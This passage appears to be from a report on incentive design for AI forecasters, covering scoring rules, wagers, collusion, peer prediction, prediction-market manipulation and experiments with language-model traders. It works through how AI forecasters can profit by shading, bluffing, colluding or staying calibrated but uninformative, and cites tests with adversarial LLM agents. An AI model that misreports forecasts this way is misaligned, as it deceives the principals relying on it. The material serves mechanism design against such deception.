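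A's outside stake then matters again, because B will use A's report to decide how much to sell, and A knows this when it seals the report. The wager counters the stake as a Brier score of size m/2 would, so the two-firm example again needs m = 80,200 to limit A's shading to one point.

Sealed reports can still be slightly biased if the participants choose how much to bet. *An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms* (Lambert, Langford and colleagues, 2014) gives an example with three players. The first has no information and thinks the event is 50 percent likely. The second bets only when it has learned that the event won't happen. The third always knows the answer. The first player's report affects its earnings more when the pot is large, which happens only when the second player has bet, so the first player does best to report about 49.4 percent. This bias disappears when wagers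 are fixed and equal.

Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, remove the bias in a version for AI models. A model that wagers w earns

w × (its own score − a benchmark − c × w)

The benchmark depends only on the other models' reports and wagers, and c is a fixed charge that makes large bets increasingly expensive. A model does best by wagering its expected advantage over the benchmark divided by 2c, or nothing if it expects to do worse than the benchmark. The size of its bet therefore shows how much better than the others it expects to do, and the operator can use the bets as weights to combine the forecasts. But the operator may have to add money to the pot, up to a limit it sets through c.

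Luo and colleagues tested this with four language models, some of which received documents the others lacked. The combined forecasts were about as accurate as those from methods that can inspect every model's internal workings. But training changed only how much each model bet, while a fixed part of the model produced the forecasts. The experiments therefore show that models can learn when they know more than their competitors, but not whether they would report honestly. The proof also covers models that learn from the others' reports, but not models that influence those reports, so A would still gain by misleading B first.

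### Why B may refuse to bet

In the $100 wager, A and B each expect to make $2, but their profits always add up to zero, so they can't both be right. Whether B should accept depends on why they disagree.

Suppose A and B started with the same probability and differ only because each has seen different evidence. A's willingness to bet at 0.7 then suggests to B that A has seen evidence for a higher probability. B makes money on average only if the true probability is below 0.6, the midpoint of the two reports. If taking this into account moves B from 0.5 to 0.6 or higher, B should decline. A should reason about B in the same way and be suspicious if B is eager to bet.

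Milgrom and Stokey turned this reasoning into the *no-trade theorem* in 1982. As Lambert and colleagues summarise it, people should not trade with each other in a zero-sum market if three conditions hold:

- They started from the same probabilities.
- They update these correctly when they get new evidence.
- All of this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

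People do bet against each other, so the theorem's conditions often fail. Bettors may be overconfident or start from different assumptions. In their 2014 paper, Lambert and colleagues avoid the theorem by assuming that people enjoy betting. AI forecasters probably don't bet for fun on their principals' behalf, but models with different training can make different forecasts from the same evidence. Such a disagreement gives both a reason to bet, because it need not mean that either has information the other lacks.

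In the two-firm example, B knows that A's forecaster is always right about demand. B's best option is to report 0.5, which loses m/8 every time. With m = 80,200, B would lose 10,025 per bet to get information that raises its average earnings by 100. B might accept a loss of up to 100, which allows a wager of 800. But that wager is equivalent to a score of size 400, which is far too small to make A honest. A still reports 0 when demand is strong, provided B trusts the report.

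### Forecasts that change the decision

All of these rewards compare forecasts with an outcome, but the forecasts may affect the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a government that orders social distancing if a forecast shows many Covid-19 infections. In a simple version, infections stay low if the government acts and rise if it doesn't, so every forecast turns out wrong. The usual solution is to ask for a separate forecast for each action, here with and without distancing. Both can then be correct, whatever the government does.

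This creates a new problem, which Othman and Sandholm identified in 2010. Suppose B can launch a product in spring, with a 50 percent chance of success, or in autumn, with a 25 percent chance. B asks one forecaster about both, picks the season with the better forecast, and can score only that forecast. If the forecaster is honest, B picks spring, and the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.75, where higher is better. If it reports 20 percent for spring and 25 percent for autumn, B picks autumn, and the forecaster expects 0.81, because outcomes with probabilities nearer 0 or 1 are easier to predict. The forecaster therefore has a reason to steer B to the worse season even if it has no stake in the launch. B never finds out, because it never launches in spring. Othman and Sandholm proved that no score that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this if B relies on one forecaster and always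 picks the option with the best forecast.

In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2025) solves the problem by adding a second forecaster and rewarding each with its own score minus the other's. An easily predicted outcome raises both scores equally, so it no longer benefits either forecaster. Hudson also has the decision-maker consider only the most favourable forecast for each option.

Suppose forecasters A and C both know the true chances. If A reports 20 percent for spring while C reports 50, B believes C and launches in spring, and A expects to score 0.09 less than C. If both report 20 percent, B launches in autumn and both earn zero, but either could gain 0.09 by switching to 50 percent. So understating spring isn't a stable way to steer B away from the better season. Overstating autumn isn't either, because B would pick autumn and the exaggerated forecast would score worse than an honest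 one. Hudson proves that honest reporting is an equilibrium and that the decision-maker takes the best action in every equilibrium. Among scores that treat all outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum scores can achieve this.

The theorem assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities, and its result can fail when they have different information, as rivals usually do. Suppose A and C both know that a spring launch has a 60 percent chance of success. Only A knows that an autumn launch has a 50 percent chance, and C thinks it has a 20 percent chance. If both report honestly, B launches in spring and A earns nothing, because A and C agree about spring. If A instead reports 61 percent for autumn, B launches in autumn. A's forecast is then 11 points too high, but C's is 30 points too low, so A expects to beat C by about 0.078. The false report benefits A because it moves B's decision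 to a season that A knows more about than C does.

The theorem also assumes that the forecasters care only about their scores. In the first case, with chances of 50 and 25 percent, A's principal might gain L if B launches in autumn. A can bring this about by reporting just over 50 percent for autumn. A loses 0.0625 times the size of the score by doing so, so the lie is worthwhile if L is larger than that. As long as C is honest, A still can't talk B out of spring by understating spring's chances. B is therefore better protected against a rival that wants to discourage it than against one that wants to lure it into a mistake. B may lose that protection too if C's principal also profits from B's mistake.

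Hudson (2024), in an earlier version of *Joint Scoring Rules*, trained small neural networks on an artificial problem with eight actions and eight outcomes. Networks trained on their own score learned to steer the decision. Their forecasts for all eight actions became less accurate overall, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scores, the forecasts and the decision-maker's results both kept improving. In some runs, the two competing forecasts came from randomly altered copies of the same network. These forecasts disagreed somewhat, but the disagreement did not lead to dishonesty. Hudson leaves a proof for forecasters with different information to future work.

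Other solutions require more of the decision-maker. B could sometimes choose at random, so that every option has some chance of being tested, but it would then occasionally have to launch in autumn. It could also pay the forecaster a share of what the decision earns. Boeken and colleagues show that adding a small proper score to such a share makes the forecasts accurate as well as useful. Between rivals, B would be giving A part of its profits, so A would have less reason to compete with B.

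### Collusion against the scorer

Forecasters can also cooperate at the expense of whoever is paying them. Suppose a sponsor pays A and B separately, each according to their own Brier score. A thinks an event has a probability of 0.4, and B thinks 0.8. They share these estimates and both report the average, 0.6.

| Outcome | Total score, honest reports | Total score, both report 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
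| The event happens | 0.64 + 0.96 = 1.60 | 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68 |
| It doesn't happen | 0.84 + 0.36 = 1.20 | 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28 |

They gain 0.08 whatever happens and can split it so both are better off. The gain is always half the squared difference between their beliefs, so forecasters who disagree more have more to gain from colluding. French noticed this for the Brier score and similar rules in the 1980s. In 2011, Chun and Shachter showed that every strictly proper scoring rule has the same weakness and named the riskless gain *arbitrage*.

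The sponsor pays more for less information. Seeing two forecasters agree may make it too confident in their number, and it can no longer tell which of them is better. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues point out in *Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities* that a third party could organise this by collecting honest forecasts, submitting the average for everyone and keeping the profit. A company that ran forecasting agents for several clients would be well placed to do it.

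Chen, Devanur and colleagues observe in *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms* that in a wager with three or more participants, one forecaster acting alone can guarantee itself a profit. Suppose A bets $100 on a forecast of 0.4 and B bets $100 on a forecast of 0.8. If C knows or can guess their forecasts, it can bet $100 on a forecast of 0.6 and make $2.67 whatever happens, even if it knows nothing about the event.

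Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) note in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* that there is a simple solution for two forecasters. If each receives its own score minus the other's, the total is always zero, so collusion can't raise it. The two-person wager has the same property.

Larger groups are harder to handle because two members can collude against a third. Freeman and colleagues found a strictly proper payment that prevents arbitrage if no one reports a probability too close to 0 or 1. But with five forecasters and reports between 0.1 and 0.9, the payments could reach about ten trillion dollars, and scaling them down would leave almost no reward for accuracy in many ordinary cases. Neyman and Roughgarden later found a formula without this restriction. Each forecaster receives its own Brier score, adjusted by an amount that depends only on the average of the others'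 reports. With this adjustment, a colluding group's total depends only on the average of the group's reports, and any change in that average lowers the total under at least one outcome.

This prevents only gains that are certain. A group could still expect to profit from a joint lie that loses money under one outcome and makes more under the other. If A and B would both profit from what the listener does with a false forecast, none of these payments stops them from agreeing on one.

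### A referee that publishes the average

Two forecasters might give their forecasts to a neutral party that publishes only the average, so that neither has to show its own. Suppose A believes the probability is 0.7, B believes it is 0.5, and both would treat the average as the best estimate. If both report honestly, the neutral party publishes 0.6.

A can do better by reporting 0.3. The referee publishes 0.4, and A, which knows its own report, works out that B reported 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5. A then averages this with its real belief of 0.7 and gets 0.6, the same forecast it would have had if it had reported honestly, while B is left with 0.4.

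In *Non-Cooperative Computation*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (2005) study when a referee can prevent this. In their main model, each participant privately knows one yes-or-no fact. Its first priority is to learn the correct answer to a question about everyone's facts, and its second is for the others to get the answer wrong. Everyone reports to the referee, which announces an answer based on the reports.

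Honest reporting then fails in two cases. In the first, a participant may already know the answer from its own information. If the question is whether any firm expects strong demand, a firm that does expect it knows the answer is yes, so it can safely report that it doesn't. In the second, a participant can always reverse the answer by changing its report. If the question is whether an odd number of firms expect strong demand, a firm that lies can reverse the announced answer to get the true one. The average has the second flaw, because A can always undo the effect of its own lie. Shoham and Tennenholtz show that honest reporting is an equilibrium for every yes-or-no question that has neither flaw.

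If a referee tells three firms whether most of them expect strong demand, a firm that lies about its own forecast may not learn the true answer. Suppose firm A expects strong demand but says that it doesn't, and the referee announces that most firms don't expect it. If neither of the other two expects strong demand, the announcement is right. If only one of them does, A's lie has reversed the true majority. A can't tell which of these happened.

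The median (the middle number) protects probabilities in a similar way. Suppose three firms believe 0.7, 0.5 and 0.8, so the true median is 0.7. If the first firm reports 0.3, the referee publishes 0.5. The first firm can infer that one rival reported 0.5 and the other reported 0.5 or more, but the true median could still be anything from 0.5 to 0.7.

This protection fails if A gains more from misleading B than from knowing the answer, because A will then lie and accept the uncertainty. In the two-firm example, a referee is no more useful than a go-between, because A already knows how strong demand is. With two forecasters, the median is also the same as the average. Neutral pooling is therefore more promising for three or more rivals that each know part of the answer and badly need the rest.

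### Questions with no observable outcome

Scores and wagers need an event that everyone can eventually check. Some questions have no such event, such as whether a cancelled product would have sold. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005), Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser propose *peer prediction*, which instead scores each participant against another participant's report.

Suppose A and B each test a new component from a supplier and privately conclude that it is reliable or unreliable. Both conclusions are equally likely beforehand, and each test is right 80 percent of the time, independently of the other. If A's test says "reliable", the chance that B's does too is

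0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

If A's test comes back "unreliable", B's has a 0.32 chance of coming back "reliable". The scorer converts A's report into the matching forecast of B's report, and gives that forecast a Brier score once B has reported. If B is honest, A expects to score 0.78 with an honest report and 0.65 with a false one, so honesty is an equilibrium.

Honest reporting isn't the only equilibrium. If A and B both say "reliable" without testing anything, each scores 0.90, more than they would by reporting honestly. This resembles babbling in cheap talk, except that here the scoring rule rewards the uninformative reports.

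*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) deals with this by using many questions at once. Its mechanism rewards two participants for agreeing about the same component and subtracts a penalty based on how often their reports match on different components. Participants who always say "reliable" match on everything, so the reward and the penalty cancel out. Honest testers agree 68 percent of the time on the same component and 50 percent of the time on different ones, so their reward exceeds the penalty. In the paper's setting, no other equilibrium gives participants a higher expected reward than honest, careful reporting.

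In peer prediction, A has only two possible reports, so an outside stake can't lead it to shade its forecast by a point or two, as it can with ordinary scores. A false report loses A about 0.13 times the size of the score, so a score about eight times as large as the stake is enough to keep A honest, provided A expects B to be honest. Someone still has to pay for that score, and A and B must not talk before they report. If their interests coincide on a question, for example because both want a third company to avoid the supplier, they can agree on a false answer that no outcome will ever reveal.

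### Competitors who train a model together

Rivals may also pool their knowledge by training a shared AI model, with each company sending updates based on its own data to a central server. *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Konstantinov and colleagues, 2023) studies companies that want a good model for themselves and a bad one for their competitors. In the simplest case, the companies all want to estimate an average, and each has some of the data. A company can add random noise to what it sends and later subtract its effect from the result, much as A did with the referee. Dorner and colleagues find that companies have an incentive to distort their updates so strongly that the shared model learns nothing useful.

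They fix this by penalising companies whose updates lie far from the others', which resembles peer prediction. A simple two-company version shows why this can work. Suppose A moves its message by a distance d from its honest estimate, and the server publishes the average of A's and B's messages. The published number moves by d/2, so B's expected squared error rises by d²/4. If each unit of B's squared error is worth k to A, A gains kd²/4. If A must pay a penalty of C times the squared distance between the two messages, its lie raises that penalty by Cd² on average. Any C above k/4 therefore makes lies of any size unprofitable. Dorner and colleagues prove that their own penalties make honesty optimal and produce models about as good as full cooperation would. They also tested the approach on a standard benchmark for training neural networks across many participants.

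This works where a Brier score failed because these companies want their competitors to be wrong in either direction, so a small lie brings both a tiny gain and a tiny penalty. In the two-firm example, A wants B's estimate to be lower, so this kind of penalty would reduce A's shading but not eliminate it, as with a larger Brier score.

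## Prediction markets with traders who want to move the price

Wagers between forecasters work only while the reports stay sealed. In a prediction market, by contrast, everyone can see the price. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents implies a 60 percent chance. Each trader can learn from earlier trades, so A and B could exchange forecasts by trading instead of talking. But if B also uses the price to decide how much to sell, A has a reason to move the price to influence that decision.

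### The logarithmic market scoring rule

An ordinary market needs a buyer for every seller, and the no-trade theorem gives B a reason to refuse whatever A offers. Under Robin Hanson's *market scoring rule*, each trader deals instead with an automated dealer that always quotes a price, and a sponsor covers the dealer's losses. Once the outcome is known, a trader that moved the price from p to p′ receives the score of p′ minus the score of p, so it profits if it improved the forecast and loses money if it made the forecast worse.

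The logarithmic version is one of the most popular. The dealer sells "yes" shares, which pay $1 if the event happens, and "no" shares, which pay $1 if it doesn't. If traders hold Y yes shares and N no shares, the dealer calculates

C = b ln(e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b))

and charges each trader the amount by which its purchase raises C. The price of a small number of yes shares is

e^(Y/b) / (e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b))

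A larger b means that a trader has to buy more shares to move the price.

Suppose b is 100 and nobody has traded yet, so the price is 0.5 and C is 69.31. A believes the event has a probability of 0.7 and buys 84.73 yes shares. This raises the price to 0.7 and C to 120.40, so A pays the increase in C, $51.08. If the event happens, the shares pay $84.73 and A makes $33.65. If not, A loses the $51.08. On average, A expects to make $8.23. It would expect $6.07 if it stopped at a price of 0.6 and $5.41 if it went on to 0.8.

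The sponsor's total payout is limited however many people trade, because each trader starts from the price the last one left, so the total depends only on the opening and closing prices. For a market that opens at 0.5 with b = 100, the sponsor pays at most $69.31.

### Trading once and trading again

A trader that acts only once and has no outside stake does best by moving the price to its belief. The deduction for the old price is fixed before the trader arrives, so the trader is in effect scored by an ordinary proper scoring rule. If it can trade again later, it may do better by hiding what it knows.

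Suppose a product will succeed only if demand is strong, which A can observe, and a supplier delivers on time, which B can observe. Each condition has an even chance of holding, so the market opens at 0.25. A trades, then B, then A again, with b = 100. If A knows that demand is strong and moves the price to 0.5 at once, it expects to make $14.38. B can then work out the answer and takes the remaining profit. If A does nothing at first, whatever it knows, B moves the price to 0.5 when the supplier will deliver and to 0 when it won't. When the supplier will deliver, which happens half the time, A then moves the price from 0.5 to 1 and makes $69.31, so it expects to make $34.66 by waiting.

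B can't take A's first trade at face value, because if it did, A could make even more by bluffing. When A knows that demand is weak, it could still buy until the price reached 0.5, losing $40.55. If the supplier was going to deliver, B would then think success was certain and might push the price to 0.99. A could then push it back to 0 and make $460.52.

Waiting is a mistake when the two traders hold overlapping evidence. Suppose A and B have each run a separate test of the same component, and each test is right 80 percent of the time. In a market that opens at 0.5, A expects to earn $19.27 by trading on its result immediately and $12.65 by letting B trade first, because B's test reveals much of what A's would have. *Market manipulation with outside incentives* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2014) describes studies from 2010 and 2013 in which the equilibrium depends on how the traders' information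 is related. It also describes a laboratory experiment by Jian and Sami in which people behaved as the theory predicts when the order of trading was fixed.

Delay and bluffing need not distort the final price if trading continues long enough. Ostrovsky proved in 2012 that, with infinitely many rounds, in every equilibrium the price ends up reflecting everything the traders jointly know, provided the contract is *separable*, meaning that the traders can't all agree on a price that their combined information would change. Until the price reflects that information, someone can expect to profit by moving it. A contract that pays if exactly one of two coins lands heads isn't separable. If A sees one coin and B sees the other, both think the chance is 0.5, and neither trades at that price, although together they know the answer.

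The theorem also assumes that traders reason perfectly. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested this with language models in 4,076 markets of four designs, each with a separable contract and three traders. In the easiest design, each trader knew the answer to one yes-or-no question, and the contract paid if at least two answers were yes. The first trader's price revealed its answer to the second. In the hardest, each trader knew two of the three answers, the contract paid if exactly two were yes, and the traders had to draw conclusions from the price not moving. The median probability of the correct outcome was almost 1 in the two easiest designs, 0.73 in the third and 0.5 in the hardest. Stronger models from early 2026 did better in all but the hardest design, where they were less often confidently wrong and more often left the price near 0.5.

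Galanis tested agents with no stake outside the market, telling some to maximise their profit over the whole market and others to consider only the current round. Neither this difference in instructions nor letting agents post public comments measurably affected accuracy. The comments averaged 40 words, against 83.5 for the agents' private notes, so the agents held back. Markets could last 3, 6 or 9 rounds, and the agents became more candid in those rounds. A trader loses no profit by revealing its information after its last trade, but some of these agents still had trades to make.

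### When A profits from the price

Chen and colleagues add a trader with an outside stake in the price. In their example, a public health agency runs a market on how severe the next flu season will be, and buys vaccines according to the final price. A vaccine maker, A, trades first and earns more from the agency if the price ends high. A second trader, B, trades once after A and has no outside stake, so it moves the price to match what it believes after seeing A's trade.

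Suppose A has either good news, which makes its belief 0.8, or bad news, which makes it 0.4. B has no information of its own, and b is 100. A earns an extra 75 outside the market if B believes the news is good. The table shows how much A expects to lose in the market by moving the price to 0.8 or 0.9 instead of to its belief.

| A's news | A's belief | Cost of a price of 0.8 | Cost of a price of 0.9 | Gain if B believes the news is good |
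|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.8 | 0 | 4.4 | 75 |
| Bad | 0.4 | 38.2 | 75.1 | 75 |

B can't trust a price of 0.8, because A would gain 75 by misleading B, and faking that price would cost A only 38.2. Faking a price of 0.9 would cost slightly more than 75, so B can trust it. When A has good news, it therefore moves the price to 0.9, even though it believes the probability is 0.8. B understands why and moves the price back to 0.8, which corrects A's overstatement and earns B an expected 4.4, the amount A gave up.

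This is how education works in Michael Spence's model of the job market, where able workers take degrees that less able workers would not find worthwhile. In the prediction market, it requires that A be willing to push the price at least as far when its news is good as when its news is bad. Chen and colleagues prove that this condition holds in a logarithmic market if A's and B's information is independent. It can fail if their information is related, because A may then expect to gain more from misleading B when A's news is bad.

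How much A can expect to lose by bluffing also depends on the scoring rule. Under the logarithmic rule, the expected loss grows without limit as the price approaches 1, so at some price it always exceeds A's stake. In a market based on a Brier score of size s, A's expected loss from overstating a belief of 0.4 is at most 0.36s. If A's stake is larger than that, even a price of 1 does not show that A's belief is higher than 0.4.

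Babbling can occur here, as in cheap talk. Chen and colleagues consider the informative equilibrium more plausible under certain conditions, partly because B should realise that A would never pay to move the price above 0.9 if its news were bad. Their proof covers only two possible pieces of news, and they expect A's behaviour to be much more complicated with three or more.

All of this assumes that B knows A has a stake. Suppose instead that B knows only the probability that A has one. If A has no stake and good news, it honestly moves the price to 0.8. If it has a stake and bad news, it can move the price to 0.8 too, at a cost of 38.2, and gain up to 75. Chen and colleagues prove that whenever the stake is large enough to make this imitation worthwhile, no equilibrium reveals all of A's information. The damage may be small if stakes are rare. If one trader in ten has a stake and good and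 bad news are equally likely, B would read a price of 0.8 as about 0.76. B can't recover the lost accuracy, because when A has good news and no stake, it has no reason to pay for a more convincing price.

A market of this kind would reveal demand in the two-firm example, because A's forecaster is always certain. When demand is weak, A can push the price of "strong demand" from 0.5 down to 0.0001. It risks about $852 but knows it will get that back with a profit of about $69. If demand were strong, the same trade would leave A $921 worse off than honest trading would, which is more than the $900 it could gain by misleading B. B can therefore take any higher price as a sign that demand is strong. A would still prefer to have no market, because it earns $1,069 on average with one, including the sponsor's money, and $1,125 without. Once the market exists, though, A gains by using it whenever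 demand is weak.

### Manipulators who ignore their losses

A costly trade is convincing only if the trader minds the cost. Huang and Shoham (2014), in *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, consider a manipulator who cares only about the final price, such as an assistant professor whose tenure may depend on a market forecasting citations to their paper. The manipulator has no information and trades before an honest trader. What happens depends on what the honest trader suspects:

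- If it knows about the manipulator, it ignores the trade.
- If it suspects nothing, the manipulator imitates a trader with the best possible news, and the honest trader believes it.
- If it is unsure, the manipulator chooses at random among several of the most favourable kinds of news, because always claiming the very best would look suspicious.

For the unsuspecting case, Huang and Shoham limit how far each trade can move the price. An honest trader stops short of the limit once the price matches its belief, while a manipulator imitating the best possible news keeps pushing the price. The organiser can therefore stop the market when all but one trader have stopped short of the limit, and use the price then.

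The simulations used two to four traders and limits from 1 to 50 percentage points. At best, the early price was a tenth as far from the right answer as the final price. With two traders and small enough limits, the manipulator was the last to stop, usually in more than 80 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent without a limit. The method helped least when honest traders also tended to have very good news. It assumes that honest traders treat each trade as their last and that the manipulator doesn't adapt to the stopping rule. A manipulator that knew the rule could presumably make one small trade to appear finished, then resume pushing the price.

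### Can manipulation make prices more accurate?

Hanson and Oprea argued in 2009 that a manipulator can improve a market. The manipulator's trades push the price away from the evidence, so anyone with better information can profit by pushing it back. These profits come at the manipulator's expense and give other traders a reason to become informed. If this attracts enough research, the average price may be more accurate than it would have been without the manipulation.

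Huang and Shoham point out that the argument assumes other traders know the average price that manipulators aim for and how much their aims vary. These traders can allow for the average, much as B could subtract a known shift from A's Brier-scored forecasts, and the profits come from the remaining uncertainty. The result concerns accuracy on average, and Hanson and Oprea derived it for a different kind of market, where a dealer sets prices after seeing the combined orders.

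The argument also requires that other traders can find the truth for themselves. If A's forecast rests on its own order book, no one else may be able to tell whether A is trying to move the price or trading on real orders. The higher profit for correcting the price is then of little use, because other traders lack the information they need to correct it.

### How long false prices last

Experiments have found that the effect of manipulation on prices lasts anywhere from about 20 minutes to at least 60 days. In a study published in 1998, Camerer placed bets on racehorses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) reports that the effect on the odds seems to have vanished within about 20 minutes of the bets. Races happen often, so bettors may largely have agreed on the right odds. Camerer suspected that some bettors drew no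 conclusions from his bets.

Hanson, Oprea and Porter ran laboratory markets in 2006 in which participants had different information about an asset's value. In some of the markets, half the participants received a bonus that rose with the median price. They tried to raise prices, but this didn't make the prices less accurate, because the others were willing to trade at lower prices. Everyone knew that there were manipulators, but not who they were. Chen and colleagues note that this anonymity would prevent a manipulator with genuine news from earning trust through a costly trade.

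Evidence from elections is harder to interpret. Rhode and Strumpf found that prices soon returned to normal after attempts to move American political betting markets in the early twentieth century. They also placed 15 bets in two related markets on the 2000 presidential election. Before the 1999 Berlin state election, a party emailed its members asking them to buy its contracts, which raised the price temporarily. Rothschild and Sethi examined a large trader who bet on Mitt Romney in 2012 in what looked like an attempt to prop up the price of his contracts. Rasooly and Rozzi object that we can't tell from historical cases what the price would have been without the manipulation.

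They therefore ran a randomised experiment in 817 markets on Manifold, a site where users bet on thousands of questions using the site's own currency. They bought "yes" in about a third of the markets until the price rose by five points, bought "no" in another third until it fell by five, and left the rest alone. This opened a ten-point gap between the first two groups, which narrowed to about 7.3 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days.

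The markets were small, with 27 traders on average, and Rasooly and Rozzi excluded any in which a five-point move would have cost more than about $2. Users could convert their winnings only into charitable donations, but a follow-up in markets whose currency could be exchanged for dollars gave broadly similar results. False prices faded faster in markets that had more traders, more comments, or an estimate for the same question on another forecasting site. This fits Rasooly and Rozzi's explanation that some traders treat the price as evidence. A five-point change may also have been small enough to seem plausible, and a much larger one might not have lasted.

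Newer platforms let individuals bet far more than the early markets did. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) cites a French trader who bet $45 million on Donald Trump in 2024 and temporarily raised Trump's price on Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets. Such a bet isn't necessarily manipulation, since the trader may believe in it. In the paper's simulation, a rich trader with a biased view shifted the price in proportion to the trader's share of all the money in the market. The shift lasted longer when other traders followed the price or were slow to revise their views.

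### Changing the outcome instead of the forecast

A trader can also profit by changing the event that a contract pays on. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, studied a Polymarket contract that pays if the price of Bitcoin rises over five minutes. After its launch in February 2026, net orders for Bitcoin on the Binance exchange jumped by about 50 percent in the final ten seconds before each deadline. When the contract was close to even odds, about a quarter of the resulting price change disappeared within the next ten seconds, whereas a change caused by real news would have lasted.

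Dai and colleagues classed the tenth of periods with the most unusual last-moment orders as manipulated. A side with at least a 90 percent chance just before the deadline normally lost 1 percent of the time, but it lost 34 percent of the time when such orders went against it. They identified 821 accounts, out of roughly 243,000, that made $8.2 million in the manipulated periods and broke even in the others. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million in the manipulated periods. The researchers selected these accounts by their profits, so the figures don't prove what any trader intended. Hedging is an unlikely explanation, though, because a trader has almost nothing to hedge when one side is nearly certain to win.

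In August 2026, Polymarket began settling contracts on an average price. The average soon covered the last 60 seconds, so a ten-second push had only a sixth of its former effect. In the 79 days before the change, 921 accounts that met the same criteria made $7.4 million in manipulated periods. Over 79 days afterwards, they made $8,000. A fifteen-minute contract had shown little sign of manipulation even under the old rule. Kalshi, a competing platform, offers fifteen-minute contracts on gold and silver, but the study covers only Polymarket.

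For A and B, this is another reason to base the contract on the strength of demand instead of the product's price. If the contract paid according to the price, A could bet on a high price and then sell fewer units to raise it.

### Markets made up of language models

A market corrects a wrong price only if some traders see what others have missed. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) tested whether copies of a language model can correct each other's mistakes this way. Ten agents running Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, answered two-option questions by trading under the logarithmic rule. Each saw the current price and bet more the further its confidence exceeded that price.

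The agents tended to be wrong on the same questions, with an average correlation of 0.70 between their errors. To convert this into a number of independent forecasters, Begin and colleagues use a formula from survey sampling:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where N is the number of agents and ρ the correlation. For ten agents this gives about 1.4, and a thousand would be worth hardly more. Accuracy behaved accordingly. Markets with 5 to 40 agents chose the right answer 66.0 to 69.6 percent of the time, while one agent answering alone managed 70.2 percent.

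Errors by models from different families had a correlation of 0.40, which makes ten agents about as informative as 2.2 independent ones. Much of the similarity seems to come from *preference optimization*, a stage of training that teaches a model to favour answers people prefer. When Begin and colleagues compared versions of the same model before and after this stage, the correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in a model with 8 billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 in one with 70 billion. If A, B and most other traders used similar models, they would probably overlook the same errors in the price.

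Begin and colleagues then instructed some agents to work out the right answer and bet against it. They compared this market with a debate in which agents read each other's arguments before answering and the adversaries argued for the wrong option.

| Adversaries among ten agents | Market accuracy | Debate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.6% | 74.0% |
| 5 | 59.2% | 67.3% |
| 8 | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| 9 | 59.6% | 44.0% |

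Debate was better when honest agents were in the majority, but with nine adversaries it did worse than guessing. The market did better than debate in that case, probably in part because agents kept their winnings from one question to the next. An adversary that bet against the truth lost money and had less to bet later, whereas in a debate it could keep arguing without any such loss. Unlike these adversaries, a manipulator with outside funds could replace the money it lost.

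In another test, a program cancelled an adversary's bet whenever the price of the right answer was already above 0.65. Accuracy with nine adversaries rose to 75.2 percent. Begin and colleagues describe this as adversaries deterring themselves, but the agents didn't choose to stop, and none had an outside stake that might have made them continue.

The models were small by 2026 standards, and the market tests used only one of them. All the questions had two answers and came from a collection built around common misconceptions, which may make errors look more correlated than they would be on ordinary forecasts. The agents claimed 90 to 100 percent confidence regardless of how often they were right, and they followed a fixed betting rule instead of planning their trades. The formula counts only right and wrong answers, so it doesn't directly measure how much information the market price contains.

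## Track records and reputation

When A's forecast rests on private data, other traders may be unable to correct it, and B may have only A's earlier forecasts to check it against. That track record can help B decide how far to trust the next forecast, and it can give A a reason to be honest now so that B will believe it later.

### How long a record has to be

Suppose A's forecaster keeps reporting 50 percent for events that it correctly believes are 70 percent likely. B wants a test that wrongly accuses an honest forecaster only 5 percent of the time and catches this one 80 percent of the time. If the events are independent, B needs about

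n = [1.645√(r(1 − r)) + 0.842√(p(1 − p))]² / (p − r)²

outcomes, where 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that match the two error rates.

| Report | True rate | Outcomes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 37 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 152 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 616 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 15,500 |

If A makes one forecast a quarter, collecting 37 outcomes takes more than nine years, and collecting 616 takes 154 years. Shading is easier to detect when probabilities are near 0 or 1. If A's forecaster is certain of strong demand each time but reports 0.9, B can reject the reports at the 5 percent level after 29 strong markets in a row.

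Real events are rarely independent. One recession can spoil dozens of sales forecasts, so a long record may hold much less evidence than its length suggests. A poor record also doesn't prove that A lied, because an honest forecaster with bad data or too much confidence can make the same errors. B can at least check whether the errors tend to favour A.

### Calibrated but uninformative

The test above checks whether A is calibrated, meaning that events it gives a probability of x happen a fraction x of the time. A forecaster can pass this test while telling B nothing. Suppose half of all events have a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, and A's forecaster knows which are which. If it reports 0.5 every time, half of the events happen and it is perfectly calibrated. Its average Brier score is 0.75, whereas honest reports would score 0.91, but B can't tell that 0.75 is low unless it knows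 that a better score was possible.

In the two-firm example, demand is strong half the time, so A can stay calibrated by forecasting a 50 percent chance of strong demand every season. B then sells 30 units, as it does when A says nothing, and A earns 1,125 on average instead of the 1,000 it would earn by being honest.

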